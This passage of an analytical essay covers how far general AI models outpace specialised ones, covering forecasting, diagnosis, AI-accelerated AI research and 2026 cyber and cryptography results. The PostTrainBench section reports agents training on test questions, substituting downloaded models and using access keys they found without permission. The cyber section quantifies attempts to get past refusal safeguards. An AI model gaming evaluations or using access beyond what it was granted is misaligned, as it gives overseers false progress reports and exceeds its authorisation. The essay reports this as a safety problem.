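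However, Google had given this version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The model's success therefore also fits Drexler's later point that general models are easy to specialise.

By late 2026, general models had gone far beyond school competitions. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, and computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the result came with a proof checked in Lean. Mathematicians still use Lean as a specialised tool,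 but they no longer need a specialised AI to find a difficult proof.

### Weather: where specialised models still lead

Specialised models still outperform general ones in some fields, including weather forecasting, where a system has to turn millions of measurements of temperature, wind and pressure into another enormous set of numbers. In December 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. GenCast could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which it said beat its previous model on 99.9% of combinations of weather variable and forecast period.

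A language model can run such a system and explain the forecast, but it would gain nothing by working through the numbers in words. In protein design, Claude likewise left the structure predictions to specialised models. Both fields have large archives of measurements and a clear way to score predictions, and neither calculation needs much language or common sense. Finding submarines in sonar recordings is a similar task, so a general model that could write a good naval strategy might still need a specialised system for it.

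### Medicine: one model in several roles

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a specialised product that uses general models. It diagnoses patients in simulated cases, starting with a little information and then asking questions and ordering tests. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared it with generalist physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives the share of cases that each diagnosed correctly:

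| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases, but they did not specialise in the diseases involved. The cases were also simulated, so the study did not test how well MAI-DxO would deal with real patients, who may be frightened or leave things out.

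An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), describes how the system uses one language model to play five doctors. The first keeps a list of likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the favoured diagnosis, the fourth watches the cost and the fifth checks for mistakes. This is very close to the division of labour that Drexler recommended, except that a single model plays all the specialists.

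With OpenAI's o3 model in these roles, the 2025 version diagnosed about 80% of the hard cases correctly. o3 alone diagnosed about 79% correctly but spent more than three times as much on tests. The general model therefore supplied most of the diagnostic skill, and the specialised arrangement mainly stopped it from ordering unnecessary tests.

### Specialised systems and specialised uses

The distinction between specialised and general AI is therefore sometimes between different systems and sometimes between different uses of the same system. GenCast forecasts the weather and cannot diagnose a patient, whatever instructions it receives. MAI-DxO is designed for medical diagnosis, but the model behind it can also write software or draft a contract. Drexler was right that useful AI would often have a bounded job, but he did not foresee how often one general model would do such jobs.

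This affects how rivals should judge a lead in a single field. If a country leads in weather forecasting because it has the best specialised weather model, a rival can respond by improving its own forecasts. If the lead comes from a general model, the owner may be able to adapt it to another field in a few weeks, or just by giving it new instructions. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". A rival that accepts this description has more reason to worry about who controls the models and the computers that run them than about whether any one machine counts as AGI.

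## AI that does AI research

A company that can apply a general model to medicine can also use it to develop the next model. Unlike a lead in weather forecasting, a lead in AI research can help the leader get further ahead. This doesn't require AGI, though people often assume it does. The oldest version of the argument describes a completely general machine, but the same reasoning applies to much less general systems.

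### One ability among many

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends only on the machine's ability to design better machines, so one that surpassed people at designing AI, and could do nothing else, could start the same process.

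In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals. The reasoning is that a specialist reaches a higher level than someone who does everything, and gets there faster. Charles Babbage applied this argument for the division of labour to mental work in 1832.

Gans applies this to a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could build one specialised AI to research how to turn wood into suitable metal, and another to seize resources from people. Gans argues that the paperclip AI would never switch on the second, because it would face the same control problem that people face with AI. The second AI would be stronger than its maker and would pursue power for its own sake, so it would keep whatever it seized.

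This comforting result depends on specialists being the only route to self-improvement, but the economic reasoning shows at most that they are a better one. The result also concerns what an AI would choose, not what a company in a race would choose. The idea of a research specialist does carry over to races because, as Drexler also thought, a company could have AI that speeds up AI research without owning any single general system.

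### When progress feeds on itself

Whether one system or many do the research, their discoveries have to outpace the growing difficulty of making new ones. Economists have a standard way to write this down, which comes from Charles Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be the research effort. The growth rate of *A*, as a percentage per year, is proportional to

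*R*^λ · *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once people have found the easy ones. If research effort stays fixed, growth slows for any β above zero.

Now suppose AI does all the research using a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so growth speeds up when λ is greater than β.

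In an example with λ = 0.8, the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. If β is 1.1, each doubling divides it by the same factor.

| Time taken | β = 0.5 | β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 4.7 years | 30 years |

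Both companies have AI that improves AI and end up with software a thousand times as efficient, but only the first has anything like an explosion. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings for the first company within about 5.3 years.

Nobody expects that to happen. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a new system has to exist before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and proves that progress cannot become infinite unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

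Ord discusses a toy example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speeds become infinite after four years. But if a new generation of machines always takes at least three months, the computers are 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then doubles every three months.

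The minimum time an improvement takes depends on what the AI improves. Designing and manufacturing a chip takes far longer than rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Whether growth would ever be infinite hardly matters to rivals. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a follower a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. By the lead-time formula, if the lead time stays the same, halving the doubling time squares the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

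### The work that people still do

The feedback condition assumes that AI does all the research. If AI instead does a fraction *f* of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and people do the rest at their old speed, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). This limit, known as Amdahl's law, holds because the remaining 1 − *f* takes as long as before, even if the AI's share takes no time at all.

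| Share of the work automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If programming took up 40% of a researcher's week, an AI that programmed perfectly and instantly would make research only 1.7 times as fast, because somebody would still have to choose the question, design the experiment, and decide whether to believe the result.

The ceiling also breaks the feedback loop, because better software no longer raises *R* once the human share of the work limits the pace. Growth then slows as new ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each further doubling of *A* would cut the growth rate by 29%, unless the company hired more people or automated more of their work.

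An AI that does AI research therefore has to be able to do nearly everything that human AI researchers do, but it can be useless at law or poetry. The ceiling is also less rigid than the formula implies, because a laboratory can reorganise itself around what AI does well. For example, it might run hundreds of cheap experiments instead of paying a scientist to think hard about which one to run.

### Systems that improve code and models

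Narrow forms of this loop already exist. Ord mentions AI systems that found better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a program and a test that scores any version of it. Gemini models generate new versions, the test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

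AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Gemini had helped to speed up the training of its own successors. The gain was small, since it would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the answer, so a person still has to decide what is worth improving.

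*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a larger part of AI research: post-training, the stage that turns a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, to improve the score of one of four small base models on one of seven tests. It had internet access but received no starter code or training data. Another AI model looked for cheating, and a run that broke the rules got the base model's original score.

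In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma model to write short programs. Its first attempt at training timed out after almost six hours, so Claude cut the number of training examples from about 203,000 to 20,000. It then finished a shorter training run, fixed a problem with a missing file and trained the model again. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The charges for using Claude came to $4.62.

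The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the pairings. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% after seeing a few worked examples, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The agents beat the developers on a few narrow targets. One agent raised Gemma to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%.

The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because Google wanted an assistant that was good at many things and the agent was optimising for one test. But it also favours the developers, who had far more computing power. The agents were general-purpose models, but they did well only at building specialised ones. Making a model good at everything means trading one ability against another, and a researcher can't work out how to do that from a single score.

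Some agents trained their models on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of making one, or found access keys and used them without permission. Rank and colleagues treat this behaviour mainly as a safety problem. It is also a problem for self-improvement, because an AI that learns to raise scores dishonestly while developing its successor will report progress that the successor does not have.

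These results date from March 2026, and scores were already rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that did better by organising the agent's work, for example with separate steps for planning and finding data. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks for a model to practise on, so that the model can learn the skill directly. A company could use a system like it to train a general model to specialise in AI research.

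### Longer tasks and better judgement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their research skills by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat skilled people at programming and optimisation.

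AI models were weaker at tasks that depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were also improving at tasks that required judgement. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

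The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and when METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for such uncertainties and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

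Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

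The biggest doubt is whether tidy tasks resemble research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean AI can do three days of any researcher's work. But a model can still be improving at both tidy and messy work, even if it is much worse at messy work.

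### Anthropic's pace

Researchers can also test whether AI speeds up research by studying a laboratory that uses it. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

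By one estimate, scores on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use knowledge of how it has sped up its research.

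Anthropic's own public estimate in August had been lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Using figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up. The company must judge whether progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether automated research is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet"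 the threshold.

If progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing power. If only software progress has accelerated, it must have accelerated by more than the total, perhaps two to three times.
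2. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, twice the software progress takes four times the labour, and three times the progress takes nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten working days for every day that passes outside the company. Staff there informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

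There are reasons to doubt such a high figure. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had questioned a claimed fourfold gain and guessed a gain of about 1.55 times instead. By Amdahl's law, AI must take over at least 90% of the work to speed it up tenfold. That is hard to reconcile with the weak judgement METR found in public models. However, Anthropic's internal models may be better, and researchers may have spent much of their time programming.

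The underlying measurement also covers less than AI progress as a whole. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than competitors' models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and laboratories can train models by trial and error.

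An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising. A doubling could be a single increase, after which progress continues at the new rate. One year of data from one company is too little to tell which is happening.

### What the dispute is about

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three types of intelligence explosion in a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also designs better chips. In the third, it builds the factories and machines that make the chips as well.

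These explosions require different breadths of ability. An AI that improves software can work entirely inside a data centre. Designing better chips requires physics and engineering, and running the whole industry takes robots and a very wide range of practical skills. The narrowest kind of AI researcher could therefore start the software explosion, which would also be the easiest for a single company to keep to itself. An explosion across the whole industry would involve so many suppliers and countries that the gains would probably spread further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* connects loops of this kind with competition between the United States and China, and warns that the mere possibility of a sudden jump could set off an intense arms race.

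Whether software progress could accelerate explosively without more computers depends on how far research labour can make up for scarce experiments. In Cotra's simple model it can, but it takes a hundred times the labour to get ten times the software progress. If nothing can replace a large experiment, extra labour eventually adds nothing. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and only a large experiment will show that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

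The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that returns to research would stay high. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can delay a whole process, and that physical resources run out. Chips are an often-cited example of ideas becoming harder to find. By the 2010s, it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s.

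This example is weaker than it looks. Over those roughly four decades, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. The pace of doubling stayed steady, so λ must have been about five times β. Ideas became harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent an acceleration if the researchers had been AIs whose numbers grew in step with transistor numbers. However, this calculation ignores chip makers' growing spending on factories, and nobody knows whether AI software follows the same pattern.

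A better objection, from Thorstad, is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for instance, needed exponentially more computing power to improve their ratings at a steady rate. The *A* in the feedback equation measures efficiency, and Ord accepts that models of this kind describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in intelligence. A million tireless AI researchers of ordinary ability would still be valuable to their owner, but they might all get stuck on the same problem.

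People also disagree about research judgement. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In an earlier discussion with Matthew Barnett, Erdil had expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* attributes Erdil and Barnett's disagreement to different views on whether agency, the ability to pursue goals over time in an unpredictable world, is much harder to build than specialised intelligence.

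If agency is the harder problem, AI could become superb at the checkable parts of research while people still had to do the rest, which would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Those who expect an early intelligence explosion think the same methods will work on the remaining parts, or that laboratories will learn to do without them. METR's results lend some support to both views, since models are still poor at designing tests but were much worse a year ago.

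Even on Erdil's view, the danger is considerable. A government that heard there was a one-in-five chance of a rival having such a system within about two years would be unlikely to wait for the experts to agree.

### What kind of system is an AI researcher?

An AI that does AI research has a specialised job. It could master that one family of tasks while lacking most of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. They list "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, which allows for such a system.

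Nobody has built an AI that does AI research from a model that knows only AI. AlphaEvolve depends on Gemini, and the agents in PostTrainBench were general-purpose models that people also use for ordinary programming. General models may be necessary for this work and not just convenient. As a laboratory gets closer to automating all of its research, it needs more judgement about unfamiliar problems, and a system with that judgement would probably be good at many other things.

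The distinction between specialised AI and AGI does not hold for AI that does AI research. A chess computer produces chess moves and AlphaFold produces protein structures, which limits what their owners can do with them. A system specialised in AI research produces other AI, which can be as broad as its owner wants, so a company could use one to build an AGI. Rosa and colleagues included continual self-improvement in their description of AGI, but a laboratory may achieve self-improvement before it has AGI.

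Rivals would also find it hard to tell how far ahead a company that had automated its research was. AlphaFold's lead was public as soon as the judges announced the scores, whereas such a company can keep the system to itself and release only an ordinary-looking product. METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce an estimate between 1.3 and 3. A competitor or a foreign government has to guess from outside, and if it guesses too high, it may race against a lead that does not exist.

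## Cybersecurity and cryptography in 2026: general models with a lead in one field

Outsiders can measure a lead in computer security more easily than a lead in AI research, because they can have a model attack a network and see whether it gets in. In 2026 such tests showed that the best general-purpose models had become highly skilled attackers, and no company had needed to build a specialised hacking AI first.

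### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, without specific training. Anthropic offered the model only to selected companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

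The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview a set of short expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any of them before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73%. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

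Small gains in reliability make a large difference in a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish in 3 attempts out of 10. At 98.4% per step, it would finish in 6 out of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview did finish in 6 out of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3, so Anthropic's first result was within reach of its main competitor.

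### The December test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder network, which simulates the computers of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it has no weak route left by the designers for models to find, and its defences are stronger.

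| Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run. Both models did original security research during the test, something the institute had not seen in its networks before.

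Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore does not show whether a model could get that foothold unaided or avoid detection on a live network.

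Twelve runs is also a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. Zero Energy is also only one network. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still failed most of the challenges.

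OpenAI has given both Astra models its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical", and the institute thinks its own results support this. The rating depends on what the models can do in that one field, so people can judge how dangerous GPT-6 Astra is to a company's network without settling the disputed question of whether it is an AGI.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access. OpenAI has made a similar division. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release Astra widely but at first limit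 its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

Restricting access by field treats a general model as a set of specialised capabilities, each with its own dangers and list of permitted users. A company can limit use in the two fields where its model is most dangerous and still sell it to lawyers and accountants. It can also change the limits in one field without retraining the whole model.

But the capabilities are not really separate inside the model. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing the program well, and defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. The safeguards therefore restrict how people can use the ability but don't remove it. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that in a test of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of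 success, someone who made twenty would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but refusals alone would be a weak barrier.

The division also does little to reassure a rival. Anthropic holds the full model whichever version it sells, and a spy who stole the trained network would get both Fable and Mythos. The danger from ordinary criminals can be judged by the version they can buy, but a foreign government has to consider the most capable version that anyone holds, including unreleased models.

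### Weaknesses in the mathematics

The year's most consequential results came from unreleased models and were in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Mythos Preview had already made some progress there. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK result was easy to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys to a weakened version. The AES result needed more expert attention.

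On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed, and they are harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw because they are in the underlying mathematics. A programmer can fix a software flaw in the existing product, but these weaknesses require everyone who relies on the mathematics to move to a different method.

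The companies are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics, which cryptographers chose to resist future quantum computers.

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from official guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many websites and messaging apps use these curves to set up secure connections. Valsorda thought that RSA, an older method, might be safe for now, which fits a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Matthew Prince, the head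 of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was more cautious and advised people to assume that anything using either method was affected.

How bad this is depends on how many steps an attack would now take, and nobody has published that number. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could perform. An attack that needed 2^110 steps would be a remarkable discovery but still useless in practice, while a rich state might be able to carry out one that needed 2^80. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. They spoke two days before the joint statement, which does not settle the matter either.

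### How governments responded

American officials acted before the companies made their announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and also saw no immediate threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

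The government may also have tried to slow the research. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters story that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November. The NSA was reportedly considering further rules that would require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work, limit commercial users' searches for weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at important findings. The Reuters story relied on two unnamed sources. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputed having asked for a pause.

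Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that telling AI companies to stop such research is unwise and would not work. Anthropic and OpenAI cited a similar view in their statement, from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is persuasive if adversaries are close behind. If they are a year or more behind, a pause could help by giving everyone else time to change their systems, provided they used it.

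The reported first look could itself alarm other countries, because a rule that kept dangerous findings from criminals would also give those findings to an agency whose job includes reading foreign governments' messages.

### How long the lead might last

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives the best available estimate of lead time. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, with or without its safeguards, so once one matches a restricted model, the restrictions no longer protect anyone from that level of skill.

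OpenAI announced at the start of September that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. If downloadable models stay as far behind the leading models as they are now, one with similar cyber skills should be available in March or April 2027.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a follower who is six or seven months behind on the same path can do tasks between a quarter and a third as long as the leader's. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, so this is only a rough guide to hacking. The ratio can also understate the practical difference, because on a task near the limit of what models can do, a short lead can take an attacker from never succeeding to always succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, never got through Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced about two months later, got through in every run it finished.

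Epoch's estimate is less reliable for the cryptographic findings because it compares available models, and the findings came from models that the companies had not released. Followers may therefore be further behind than the estimate suggests. But they now know that there is something to find, as AlphaFold 2's rivals did after CASP14.

### Could such a lead be decisive?

Secrecy is the best reason to think so. A country that can read its rival's messages without the rival knowing may keep the advantage for years. It could learn the rival's military plans and negotiating positions, and might get into the networks that control weapons or hold trained AI models. An attacker can also practise, because many governments and companies use the same commercial software. It can buy a copy and test an attack on it as often as it likes, whereas nobody can rehearse the destruction of a submarine fleet.

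A lead in code-breaking can also expose messages sent years earlier. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a later change of encryption method cannot protect data that someone has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Some of the data will be exposed if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to change to a safe method, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break the old one. A diplomatic file that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk from an attack that becomes possible in 10 years, even if the government changes its encryption tomorrow.

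However, codebreakers can lose their access suddenly. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could not read those submarines' messages for about ten months. The Germans made the change without having discovered that Britain was reading their messages. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their move to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If other important users moved as quickly, the weaknesses would soon be useless against new messages, but many will not because old equipment is hard to replace.

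Software flaws are fixed sooner when defenders search for them too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as noting that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers what was wrong. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026). Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI still favours attackers because defenders cannot use it as freely. This seems right for a hospital with old computers, but less clearly so for a large software company, which can search its own code before releasing it.

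The separate discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI are strong evidence against a lasting monopoly. If two companies at a similar level could both find weaknesses within a few months, a third at that level probably could as well. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. If the overlap is large, a rival will probably rediscover what the leader knows, but if it is small, the rival may find something the leader has missed. Suppose each company had found four weaknesses and three were the same. A standard method ecologists use to estimate animal populations multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 4 × 4 / 3, or about five weaknesses in all. If only one were the same, the estimate would be 16, and most would still be undiscovered.

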